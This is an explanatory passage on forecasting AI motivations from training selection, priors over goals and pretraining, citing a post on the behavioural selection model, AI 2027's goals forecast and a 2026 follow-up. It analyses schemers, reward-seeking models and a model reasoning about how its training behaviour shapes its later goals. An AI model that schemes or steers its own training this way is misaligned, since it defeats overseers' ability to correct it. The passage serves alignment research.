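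The same post proposes predicting an AI's motivations by combining a prior over motivations with how strongly training selects for the behaviour they cause. Training can select very strongly for schemers, reward-seeking models, and models with a suitable mixture of narrower motives, so selection on behaviour alone doesn't distinguish them. The number of possible schemer goals is only one part of the prior, alongside simplicity, speed and habits left over from pretraining. A commenter objected that counting arguments aren't valid unless they refer to the prior of actual neural networks. The post acknowledges that its approach won't help much if motivations depend strongly on the path training takes.

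AI 2027's *AI Goals Forecast*, a supplement to a scenario about the development of advanced AI, also lists the possibility that a model's final goals depend on the prior over goals that pretraining creates. Prior volume under random weights would then be a poor guide to later stages of training, even if it accurately predicted the result of pretraining. A goal that is rare among random networks might be common among pretrained ones, for example because people often write about it.

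A model's own deliberation could also change its goals. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026) says that the original post left out this effect, which might be the main cause of a model's motivations. A model might reason about how its actions in training will affect its later goals. If this reasoning affects what the model does, and therefore what it learns, then how reachable a goal is depends partly on how a model with that goal behaves during training. Binary perceptrons and matrix factorizations have no counterpart to this.
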